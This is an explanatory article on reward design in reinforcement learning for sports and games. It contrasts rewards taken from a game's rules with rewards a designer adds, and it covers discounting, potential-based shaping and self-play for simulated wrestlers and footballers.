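# Rewards from a game's rules and rewards written by a designer in reinforcement learning for sports

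## Rewards that come with a game and rewards that a designer adds

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical signal. Researchers have used it to train simulated footballers, wrestlers and racing drivers, as well as robots that fly drone courses or play table tennis. Someone has to decide what earns a reward in each system. Rewards can come from the rules of the sport, which already count wins, goals and points. A designer can also add rewards for things that ought to help, such as staying near the ball. Many systems use both kinds, including several with a reputation for learning from wins alone.

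### The parts of a learning problem

Suppose a program controls one team in a football match. The program is the agent, and everything outside it (the pitch, the ball, the other team, the referee) is its environment. At each time step, say ten times a second, the agent receives the state, which describes where the players and the ball are, how fast they are moving, the score and the minutes left. The agent then picks an action, such as a pass or a sprint. One step later the environment returns a new state and a reward, a single number that may well be zero for most of the match. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

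A good pass may earn nothing at the moment of the pass and lead to a goal eight seconds later. For this reason the agent tries to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode (here, the match):

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a goal ten seconds (100 steps) away counts for about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. A ninety-minute match lasts 54,000 steps, so at kick-off the weight of a win at the final whistle is a decimal with more than 200 zeros after the point. With γ = 0.9999, that weight would be about 0.005. Since luck and opponents affect what happens, the agent can only maximise its expected return.

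These definitions follow *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The chapter gives the natural rewards for chess as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. It says a chess agent should get nothing for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might then find a way to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, likewise assumes that the designer states the goal through the reward and leaves the agent to work out how to reach it.

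This advice is hard to follow because a football agent that begins with random movements will almost never score, let alone beat a competent team. If every match ends in the same defeat, the rewards don't indicate which actions were better. The textbook chapter suggests that designers put useful knowledge about the game into the agent's starting policy or its starting estimates of how good each state is, but many designers put it into the reward.

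### Who supplies the reward, and how often it comes

A rule-given reward is computed from events that the rules of the game already count. A designed reward is a term that a person or a program writes to encourage behaviour that should help. The source of a reward is separate from its frequency. In practice, rule-given rewards are often rare and designed rewards are often frequent, but sport has examples of every combination.

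| | Frequent | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| **From the rules** | −1 for each stroke in golf; a point at the end of each badminton rally | The result of a football match |
| **From a designer** | A small payment at every step for being close to the ball | A one-off bonus for an agent's first touch of the ball |

A reward is usually called sparse if it is zero at nearly all steps and dense if it is non-zero at most steps. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the golf example, which is strictly dense because each step is a stroke and every stroke gives a reward of −1. In badminton, whether the rewards are sparse depends on what counts as a step. If the agent makes one decision per shot, a point arrives every few steps. If a robot sends commands to its motors a hundred times a second, a ten-second rally takes a thousand steps, so the same points are sparse.

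The same chapter gives an example of one task that can be rewarded at two frequencies. An agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. The designer can give a reward of +1 for every step on which the pole stays up, or give −1 when it falls and zero otherwise, with future rewards discounted. In both versions the best policy is to keep the pole up for as long as possible. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) observes more generally that many different rewards can specify one task, in the sense that the best policy under each does equally well on it. These rewards can differ greatly in how quickly an agent learns from them.

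*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) argues that sparsity alone is a poor guide to a task's difficulty. It defines reward density as the share of all possible transitions between states that give more than the base reward, which is whatever most transitions give, typically zero. A task has sparse rewards if that share is above zero but far below one. By this definition, golf has a reward density of zero even though every stroke gives −1, because −1 is the base reward and no stroke gives more. That seems right given how little the agent can learn from any one reward. A superb drive and a shot into the bushes both receive −1, and the difference appears only in the number of strokes still to come.

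Researchers have no standard terms for the source of a reward. People sometimes informally call rewards that come from a game's rules "organic". Papers more often use "sparse" for a reward for the task itself. In *R^2E* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, the "sparse" condition gives the agent a "task-level signal" only when it completes the task, and the "human" condition uses the dense rewards that researchers wrote for the benchmarks. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), about a strategy video game, uses the clearer terms "outcome reward" and "handcrafted reward". A result reward is the narrowest kind of reward that comes from the rules, and the agent receives it once, at the end of the game, for winning, drawing or losing.

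### From the match result to the distance from the ball

Several kinds of reward lie between one based only on the match result and one that is entirely designed. A designer who finds the match result too rare usually turns first to the score. Goals and points still come from the rules, and *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* (2019) describes it as customary in games to convert changes in the score into rewards. But rewarding score changes alters the objective. A team that wins one match 6–0 and loses two 0–1 has a goal difference of +4, while a team that wins all three 1–0 has a goal difference of +3. An agent rewarded for goal difference would prefer the first record, even though it has two fewer wins.

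Other rewards are for events that the rules recognise but that do not decide the contest alone, such as passing a gate in a drone race, landing a punch in boxing or capturing a piece in chess. The organisers of a race set the positions and order of the gates, so a designer who rewards passing a gate adds only the reward. Designers can also reward quantities that the rules do not mention, such as a striker's distance from the ball or how fast a drone is approaching the next gate.

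With each move away from the result, the reward generally comes sooner after the action that earned it, and it rests more heavily on an opinion about how to win. Some of these opinions are very safe. A drone cannot finish the course without passing the gates. Others hold only up to a point: a footballer who never approaches the ball is useless, but eleven footballers who all crowd around it play badly. (A designer can also pay for approach in a form that provably leaves the best policy as it was, known as potential-based shaping.)

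A designed term can serve a goal other than winning. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, minus a small penalty for jerky motion because the designer also wants smooth movement. Similarly, the owner of a table tennis robot wants to keep its joints intact, which the rules of table tennis don't cover.

### What the rules leave open

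A game's rules rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. A learning agent needs numerical rewards, though, and a designer usually has to choose them.

With only two possible outcomes and no discounting, any pair of numbers that puts a win above a loss favours the policy that wins more often. When draws are possible, the choice of numbers can change which policy is better, even if the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Suppose a team can play cautiously, with a 30% chance of winning, 50% of drawing and 20% of losing, or boldly, with chances of 45%, 15% and 40%. If a win, draw and loss are worth +1, 0 and −1, cautious play averages 0.10 and bold play 0.05. With the 3, 1 and 0 points of a football league, cautious play averages 1.4 and bold play 1.5. A designer can copy a league's published points, but knock-out cups and friendly matches don't provide any.

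It is harder to decide whether the margin of victory should count. In a well-studied example from ice hockey, a team that is losing near the end may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. Chance's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play* gives scoring rates from an analysis by Asness and Brown. At even strength, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. A team without its goalkeeper has a 1.97% chance of scoring and a 4.3% chance of conceding. An agent rewarded by goal difference would never remove the goalkeeper, because doing so loses about 0.023 goals every ten seconds on average. The better choice can change if the reward is league points. A win is worth 2 points, a defeat in overtime 1 and a defeat in normal time 0, and Asness and Brown value a tie at the end of normal time at 1.5. For a team one goal down with ten seconds to play, keeping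 the goalkeeper is worth roughly 0.010 points and removing him roughly 0.030, because, as Asness and Brown write in a passage quoted by Big Think, "losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one".

A reward for the result alone can teach an agent to take risks that a reward for the margin would discourage. It also teaches carelessness. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned by playing against itself with a reward only for the result. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) points out that once victory looks certain, such an agent often makes moves that people find plainly inferior, because a narrow win earns the same reward as a crushing one. Occasionally these moves add up and the agent loses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, by Kong, Ram and Yu, compared the method with exact solutions of Connect Four and Chomp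 and found that its play was strong but not perfect, even judged by results alone.

Go programmers have long believed that training a program to maximise its winning margin does not work. In principle, though, an agent that could predict final scores perfectly would lose nothing by maximising them, because Go has no element of chance and the move with the best score also wins whenever a win is available. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) tested the belief. Its first version compared two programs from the same training pipeline on the small 9×9 board, one trained to predict the score difference and the other to predict wins and losses. The score-trained program ended up about 1,500 points weaker on the Elo scale, a rating system based on match results, which means it would win about one game in 5,600 against the other. A strong amateur who studied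 its style found it unable to give up points to improve its chances of winning.

The revised version of the paper offers an explanation that also fits the hockey coach. When an agent that plays for the result is losing, it should pick moves that make the final score more variable, even if they lower the average. Go has no dice, but an agent with imperfect predictions still faces uncertainty, and the paper proposes that this has the same effect as chance. The explanation is plausible. The 1,500-point gap is a less certain measure of the effect because it comes from one training run that stopped improving early, so some of the gap may be due to the training rather than the target.

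The finding does not hold for every game and method. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) reports the opposite for Carcassonne, a board game in which players lay tiles and score points. The programs did not learn from match to match. They chose each move by running 400 simulations of how the game might continue and averaging the rewards. In two sets of 50 games, the version that used the score difference as its reward beat the version that used +1, 0 and −1 by 48 to 2 when it moved second and by 45 to 4 when it moved first. A likely reason is that a few hundred simulations do not separate good moves from middling ones very well if each produces only a win or a loss.

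Some designers compromise between the two kinds of reward. KataGo, an open-source Go program, gives extra reward for larger wins, along a curve that Schmidt and colleagues note was tuned by hand. They propose avoiding such tuning by giving the agent only the ordering of outcomes. At the end of a game, the agent receives a reward of 2f − 1, where f is the fraction of recent training games that had a worse outcome for its side. A result better than three quarters of recent games therefore earns 0.5. As the agent improves, the comparison games improve too, so the same result earns a smaller reward.

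The test game was a race between two chess kings on a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by reaching the far end or capturing the other king, and quicker wins rank higher. Agents rewarded only for the result struggled against a perfect opponent, failing to finish winning positions before the game timed out. Agents with a hand-written bonus for speed learned quickly, though they had an advantage because the same formula scored the test. The agent that learned only from the ranking of outcomes started slowly because it had no past games for comparison, but it then learned optimal play in a comparable time.

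This shows that a designer can avoid writing a trade-off between winning and winning fast, but not that the trade-off has gone away. Under the percentile rule, the slowest win ranks next to the slowest loss, or next to a draw if there are any, and earns a reward that is only slightly higher. Schmidt and colleagues saw that people regard the gap between winning and losing as larger than that, and added a variant with a bonus for winning. Somebody has to choose the size of that bonus, and somebody also had to decide that quick wins rank above slow ones, since the rules of the king race don't rank wins by speed.

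The remaining choices, the discount factor and the time limit, look more like technical settings, but they also change the task. Any discount factor below 1 makes an early win worth more than a late one and a late defeat better than an early one, although the rules of chess make no such distinction. Leaving out the discount can also be a mistake. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has an exercise about a robot that earns +1 for escaping from a maze, with no discount and no penalty for time. The robot shows no improvement because it earns the same reward for escaping after ten thousand steps as after ten. In the king race, the researchers called a draw after 180 single moves, so a player that would have won slowly draws instead.

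Opponents matter most for a result reward, because the same policy may win every match in one league and lose every match in another. The StarCraft researchers used the same win-or-loss reward at several difficulty levels. It worked well at low levels, as did their handcrafted reward, but did relatively poorly at level 7. Self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, makes a result reward usable partly because it supplies opponents of about the right strength.

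### Generality, specification error and engineering cost

Three criteria help compare the rewards in actual systems. The first is generality, or how well a reward carries over to other tasks and opponents. A reward of +1 for a win applies unchanged to chess, wrestling and football, but a reward for being close to the ball is meaningless in a swimming race. A reward can apply to every opponent even if the agent trained with it has learned to beat only one.

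Specification error is a gap between what the reward encourages and what the people who set the task want. The standard example is a chess agent that captures pieces but loses the game. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* reports a case from actual training, in which agents trained on the game's own running score sometimes ignored the chance to attack the enemy base and missed their best opportunity to win. Because that score came with the game, the case shows that rewards supplied by a game can also be misspecified. Whether a reward is misspecified also depends on what the user wants. A Go program that wastes points in a won position is acceptable to a tournament player but not to a student who wants to know the best move, and Pasqualini and colleagues name teaching as one of the uses in which this habit is a problem.

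Engineering effort means writing a reward, testing it and adjusting the weights of its terms. In *RDA* (2026), another paper on automated reward design, the baseline that takes the least effort gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The more laborious one uses rewards that benchmark developers wrote by hand, with separate terms for balance, distance to the goal and so on. The paper describes these as "expert human engineering effort". Training time matters too, because an agent may need far more practice to learn anything from a reward that takes one line to write. Programs can now do some of the writing. Eureka, one of the systems compared in *R^2E*, generates dense rewards in batches from a description of the task and refines the best performer. This saves a specialist's time but uses computing time on candidates that fail.

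## Early football and bicycle agents, and when added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Two agents from the 1990s, one riding a simulated bicycle and the other playing football, became the standard examples of how designed rewards can fail. Each learned to collect a bonus repeatedly without finishing its task. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discussed both failures in a paper that also proved which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

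### Bonuses that an agent can collect again and again

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

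Klassen reduces the problem to a bicycle on a short row of positions. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. After a little over a hundred of these pairs, the agent has collected more reward than it would by riding straight to the goal, and it can repeat them forever.

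The football agent received a reward for touching the ball, which seems sensible because a team needs the ball to score. Ng, Harada and Russell reported that it learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible. Parr's (2024) lecture slides, *Shaping*, describe an agent that "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score. Parr gives no figures, but the bonus need not be large to produce this behaviour.

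Suppose a practice drill lasts one minute, or 600 steps, and ends early if the agent scores. A goal earns 1 and each touch earns 0.01. An agent that touches the ball on every second step makes 300 touches, worth as much as three goals, so it can earn more by touching the ball than by scoring. Discounting doesn't solve the problem. With γ = 0.99, the 300 touches are worth about 0.50 at the start of the drill, while a goal ten seconds away is worth 0.37 and ten touches on the way to it add less than 0.10.

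The designer could cut the bonus to 0.001. Without discounting, staying at the ball then earns 0.3 over the minute, which is less than a goal. But a beginner might score with only one shot in five and lose the ball for the rest of the drill when it misses. Its shot is worth about 0.2, so it still earns more by staying at the ball. A bonus small enough for a skilled agent can therefore be too large for the beginner it was meant to help.

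Parr's version of the bicycle story has a similar risk. The added reward is for balancing, and the agent circles because turning towards the goal might tip the bicycle over. Randløv and Alstrøm give the simpler explanation that their reward took no account of riding away from the goal.

Andre and Teller (1999) avoided the problem in *Evolving Team Darwin United* by ranking the rewards for their football team. They used genetic programming, which scores a population of programs and produces new ones by recombining and altering the better ones. They expected goals and wins alone to provide too little to learn from, so they also scored teams for getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it in the other half, and moving at all. They scaled the scores so that each achievement outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Getting near the ball counted in thousandths of a point and kicking it in hundredths,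 while a goal was worth a full point and a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. They also capped the two smallest scores in each match so that a team could not accumulate them by hovering near the ball.

Once a team could score goals, the lesser items had almost no effect on its ranking. Darwin United finished in the middle of the standings at the 1998 RoboCup simulation tournament, with one win, one draw and one loss. Andre and Teller report no comparison with an unranked score, so it's hard to know how much the ranking contributed. They also gave the first generation some simple routines for running to the ball and kicking it, which took about two hours to write, and increasingly difficult opponents.

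This ranking works because genetic programming scores a whole match at once. A reinforcement learning agent usually needs rewards for single steps, and Ng, Harada and Russell addressed that case.

### Paying for a change in potential

Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the designer thinks the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

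F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. The agent gains reward for reaching a more promising state and gives it back on leaving. The theorem is that, under conditions on how episodes end, any policy that is best with the added reward is also best without it, and vice versa. This holds for any choice of Φ, including a foolish one.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a short proof. Take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and let U be its return from the ordinary rewards. The return with shaping is

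U + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

= U − Φ(s₀) + [γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

= U − Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent's policy cannot change that. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the order of the policies stays the same and a nearly optimal policy is as far from the best as it was before.

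To see how this changes the football example, let Φ be 1 near the ball and 0 away from it, with γ = 0.99. The agent receives these shaping rewards:

| Move | Formula | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the ball to near it | γ × 1 − 0 | 0.99 |
| Near the ball to near it | γ × 1 − 1 | −0.01 |
| Near the ball to away from it | γ × 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Away from the ball to away from it | γ × 0 − 0 | 0 |

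With γ = 0.99, an agent that starts near the ball receives −1 for leaving and 0.99 for returning one step later. The discounted total is γ² − 1, or about −0.02, and can't be positive for any γ up to 1. Standing beside the ball for two steps gives the same total. An agent that starts away from the ball, runs in and runs out again gets zero. Leaving and returning therefore has no advantage over waiting, and only the reward for goals makes one policy better than another.

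If a designer uses negative potentials, an agent can earn a positive total of added reward by going around a loop. But it would earn the same total by waiting for the same number of steps, so the loop gives it no advantage.

Parr notes that designers sometimes leave out the discount and add a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the example, running in then adds 1 and running out subtracts 1 a step later, so each visit adds a net discounted reward of 1 − γ, or 0.01. The progress reward in drone racing, which equals the distance gained towards the next gate, has this undiscounted form.

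The theorem also has a converse, that any added reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy in at least one task. Such a reward can still be harmless in other tasks, but Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a designer who uses one has to rely on assumptions about the task's rewards and about how actions change its states.

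### Episode endings, starting estimates and several agents

In a task that ends, no later step cancels the final state's potential. Designers must therefore set the potential to zero in every final state, and Müller and Kudenko stress that this includes episodes cut short by a time limit. Suppose the football drill has no discounting and a designer leaves Φ at 1 when time runs out near the ball. An agent that started away from the ball then gets a total reward of 1 for finishing beside it, the same as for scoring, so it should never shoot, because a shot might miss.

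The same problem arises if a designer adds a constant to every reward. While an episode continues, this is equivalent to giving every state the same potential. But the potential should drop to zero when the episode ends, and here it does not, so a positive constant encourages the agent to prolong the episode.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how shaping affects an agent during learning. Many agents keep a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, the agent moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

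Wiewiora compared two such agents, the first of which received shaping rewards. The second did not, but its table started with Φ(s) added to every Q-value for state s. He proved that the same experience always changes both tables by the same amounts, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enters the first agent's calculation through the reward and the second's through the starting estimates. The tables therefore continue to differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state and doesn't affect which action has the highest Q-value. As a result, the two agents behave identically under nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions.

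A potential therefore works like a first guess that experience gradually corrects. For small tasks, Wiewiora suggests writing the guess directly into the table of estimates. Large tasks may need a neural network instead of a table, and shaping is more convenient there because it is hard to set a network's starting estimates to chosen values.

A bad guess can still slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which an agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. The time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task if the starting estimates are too low, but it grows only polynomially if they are too high and the task involves no chance.

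A bad guess can do lasting harm when several agents learn together. Devlin and Kudenko studied Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. If the other agents' policies are fixed, potential-based shaping lowers an agent's return by the same constant whichever policy it chooses, so the equilibria stay the same. But many games have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the agents reach by changing what they try first.

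They demonstrated this with a small game for two agents. The first agent can choose a safe branch that pays 9. Otherwise both agents must choose between two actions, and they receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Devlin and Kudenko trained four sets of agents, repeating each experiment 100 times:

| Added reward | Where the agents settled |
|---|---|
| None | Matching actions 72% of the time |
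| Potential highest for matching | Matching actions 100% of the time |
| Potential highest for failing to match | The safe branch, and never matching actions |
| Ordinary bonuses, largest for failing to match | Failing to match |

The agents with the bad potential received a reward of 9 instead of 10, but they did not learn to mismatch, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. They settled after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 without shaping, so faster learning did not mean a better result. The ordinary bonus for failing to match was 30, which outweighed the loss of 10 and created a new equilibrium. Footballers on the same team have a similar problem when a pass is useful only if a teammate runs to meet it.

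### When shaping saves practice

For a single agent, the theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but the agent may not find it any faster. According to Klassen, the ideal potential is V*(s), the best policy's return from state s. Every optimal action then has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent only has to look one step ahead.

Müller and Kudenko showed that learning can fail even with V* as the potential. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. If the Q-values start at 1, every untried action looks better than the ones the agent has tried, so it has to test them all, perhaps several times. If they start at −1, a poor action can look better than the untried ones as soon as the agent tries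 it, and the agent keeps repeating it. Starting at zero led to fast learning, but the results took longer to become stable. A starting value 0.01 away from zero removed that delay.

The size of the potential also affects learning. In the football example, scoring earns 1 for the goal but also ends the episode, which takes away the potential of 1 for being near the ball, so the total for that step is zero. If the Q-values started at zero, the agent would learn nothing from its first goal. With a potential of 0.5 near the ball, the scoring step earns 0.5 and the agent has a reason to repeat it. More generally, Müller and Kudenko calculate that if Q-values start at zero, the potential must be less than the reward for the goal.

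A potential that rises smoothly can also penalise a good move. Suppose it increases evenly from 0 at 50 metres from the ball to 1 at the ball, and an agent jogs towards the ball at 4 metres per second, or 0.4 metres per step. At 25 metres, each step earns about 0.003. At 5 metres, the same step loses about 0.001, because the discount takes away more than the step adds. Standing still there would lose 0.009, so jogging is still better, but an agent whose Q-values started at zero may respond to the loss by trying something else first. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential gives some misleading rewards like this. They propose shifting the potential of every non-final state by a constant that compensates for the starting estimates and the usual reward. The shift can make the last step of an episode more misleading, so it is less suitable for short episodes.

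Designers rarely know V*, but a rough estimate may be easy to write. Klassen describes two that Ng, Harada and Russell used. In a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction, they divided the number of squares to the goal by 0.8 and made the result negative. In the other task, an agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, much as a drone has to pass gates in order. The potential rose from −0.9t with no flags to −0.1t with all four, where t is an estimate of the steps needed.

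Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out how much practice an estimate of this kind can save. In their main example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze without knowing where the goal is. If it explores every unfamiliar place, it will search both halves. A good estimate of each position's value lets it ignore the wrong half, so it searches about 50% fewer states.

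Their analysis requires the true value of every state to be at most β times the estimate, for some β of at least 1. If β is 2 and the estimate for a corridor is 0.2, the corridor is worth at most 0.4, so an agent with another route worth 0.5 can safely skip it. If β were 10, the limit would be 2 and the agent would have to explore the corridor. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate, but it is most useful when it is low for bad states without being far too low for good ones.

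Gupta and colleagues measured learning efficiency by regret, the total reward lost over all episodes by not playing optimally from the start. In their bound, the regret from states that the estimate rules out grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes. For the remaining states it grows with the square root, so a hundred times as many episodes gives ten times the regret. Their algorithm used the estimate to adjust the bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states and to cap the values it learned. It did not add F to the reward, so these results do not apply directly to Ng, Harada and Russell's formula.

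Researchers have recently tried to avoid writing potentials by hand. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) used the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so the potential improves as the agent learns. They proved that the method converges for agents that store their value estimates in a table, and they reported faster training with neural networks on Atari video games. *APF+* (2025) also learns a potential from the agent's experience in games, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets one from a model trained on images and text.

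The potentials in these methods change during training, but the theorem can still hold. The potentials cancel as long as the agent gives back, on leaving a state, the same potential it received on arriving. Müller and Kudenko point out that Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because a changing potential is not just a first guess. *Reward-Zero* (2026) warns that many learned exploration rewards do not meet the theorem's assumptions and can bias the policy. A neural network that produces a reward for each step doesn't have the theorem's guarantee unless someone converts its output into a difference of potentials.

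Accounts differ on how widely designers use potential-based shaping. Parr writes that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper. Gupta and colleagues write that designers rarely use the unbiased form and that most applications rely on carefully tuned rewards that may change the best policy. Both could be right if many designers now reward improvement but fewer include the discount factor and set the potential to zero at the end of an episode.

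## Simulated wrestling and fighting games: training on the result of the match

A designer who doubts that a bonus is safe throughout training can use it at the start and then remove it. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, did this with simulated wrestlers, runners and footballers. They first rewarded the agents for basic movements such as standing and walking, then gradually reduced this reward to zero and trained the agents on the results of their matches.

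### A designed reward that fades away

The agents had one of two bodies in a physics simulator. The "ant" had four legs and eight motorised joints, while the humanoid had 17 motorised joints. Each agent controlled its joints directly, so an untrained humanoid could not even stand up. Bansal and colleagues built four games for two players:

| Game | Result reward | Reward for basic movement |
|---|---|---|
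| Run to Goal: reach the far side first | +1,000 for the winner, −1,000 for the loser; −1,000 each if nobody arrives | Forward speed, standing, being close to the goal |
| You Shall Not Pass: a runner tries to get past a blocker | +1,000 and −1,000, but a blocker that stops the runner and is not standing at the end gets 0 | Runner: as above. Blocker: standing, keeping the runner far from the goal |
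| Sumo: knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | +1,000 and −1,000; −1,000 each for a draw | Standing, being close to the centre |
| Kick and Defend: a penalty kick | +1,000 and −1,000, with extra terms for the goalkeeper | Kicker: forward speed, standing, being close to the ball, moving the ball close to the goal. Goalkeeper: standing in front of the goal, keeping the ball away from it |

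The movement rewards also included small penalties for effort and hard impacts. Bansal and colleagues adapted them from earlier work on walking and did not tune their weights.

The result rewards also included some design choices. In sumo, both wrestlers received the same penalty for a draw as for a defeat, which favours attacking. A successful goalkeeper earned another 500 points for touching the ball and 500 for standing at the end, because these bonuses made its defending look more realistic. A goalkeeper lost 1,000 points for leaving its area. These terms stayed in place throughout training.

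To fade out the movement reward, Bansal and colleagues used a weight α. If sₜ is the movement reward at step t and R is the result reward, the agent received

rₜ = αsₜ at every step before the last

rₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)R at the last step

The weight α ranges from 1, where only movement counts, to 0, where only the result does. It fell linearly to 0 over 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 for Kick and Defend. Bansal and colleagues put this phase at about 10–15% of a typical run, but 500 rounds at 409,600 steps each is still about 205 million steps.

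They found the movement reward crucial, because agents without it could not discover how to win. They also trained some agents on the full movement reward and the result reward throughout. In repeated sets of 800 games of sumo and Kick and Defend, the agents with the fading reward beat these "by a margin". The agents with the permanent reward also needed more practice. With the permanent reward, wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and goalkeepers learned to stand but not to defend. Kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which a goalkeeper trained with the fading reward easily stopped.

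The size of the rewards suggests why the wrestlers didn't fight. A humanoid earned 5 for every step it stayed upright, and the discount factor was 0.995. Suppose a bout can last 500 steps and an attack would settle it after 100. Leaving out the smaller terms, the discounted returns are roughly:

| Outcome | Result reward only | With a permanent reward for standing |
|---|---|---|
| Win after 100 steps | 606 | 1,000 |
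| Defeat after 100 steps | −606 | −212 |
| Draw after 500 steps | −82 | 837 |

If the alternative is a draw, an agent rewarded only for the result should attack when its chance of winning is above 43%. With the permanent reward for standing, it should attack only when its chance is above 87%.

The agents with the fading reward learned several skills that no reward term described. Blockers raised an arm and runners learned to duck under it. Wrestlers knocked opponents over with their heads, and kickers moved quickly from side to side to deceive the goalkeeper.

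Bansal and colleagues also tested whether wrestling skills carried over to another task by putting a humanoid wrestler in simulated wind and comparing it with a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent. In the weakest wind, the wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 steps and the walker for 179. In the strongest, the wrestler lasted 123 steps and the walker 95. The comparison favoured the wrestler because, although it had never trained in wind, it had practised keeping its balance while an opponent pushed it.

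### Why evenly matched opponents help

Self-play gives an agent opponents of about its own strength. To see why this makes a result reward more useful, suppose a win is worth +1, a defeat is worth −1, and the agent wins with probability p. Its average reward is 2p − 1. The square of the reward is always 1, so the variance, which measures how much the reward differs from match to match, is

1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

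The variance is 1 at even odds, about 0.04 when the agent wins one match in a hundred, and zero when it never wins. Bansal and colleagues used a learning method that compares each return with the return the agent expected, then makes the actions that led to better returns more likely. An agent that nearly always loses or nearly always wins rarely gets a return far from the one it expected, so it has little to learn from.

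Variance alone doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn, since deciding matches by coin toss would also give a variance of 1. Small improvements in skill must also change the results. On the Elo scale, a gain of 10 points raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51.4%, but only from 1% to 1.06%. The number of matches needed to distinguish a small gain from luck is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is the chance of winning, so an agent needs about 25 times as many matches at 1% as at 50%.

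Self-play automatically provides a series of opponents, each slightly stronger than the last, that a designer would otherwise have to find or build. The designer still has to decide which past copies of the agent to use. Bansal and colleagues found that if agents always faced the latest version of their opponent, one side could pull ahead early and the other never recovered. They compared four ways of choosing opponents in sumo by having the resulting agents play each other. Humanoids trained only against the latest version won 25% of their matches on average, while those trained against versions from the later half of the opponent's history won 63%.

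Ants did best when they trained against opponents from the whole history, winning 50% of matches, compared with 34% when they trained against only the latest version. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random is still a useful opponent in a small ring, but an untrained humanoid falls over, so practising against it gives a win every time and teaches very little.

### What self-play does not solve

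Two equally skilled agents don't always have an even chance of winning. In Run to Goal, two beginners both fail to reach the goal and get −1,000 each, so every match has the same result. In Kick and Defend, a beginner's shots almost never go in, so the goalkeeper wins nearly every time without knowing how to defend. Self-play can't help until the results sometimes vary, which is why Bansal and colleagues needed the movement reward. Some later boxing agents learned to move before they started competing. *Neural MMO* (2019), about a game world with many competing agents, describes competition as "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself".

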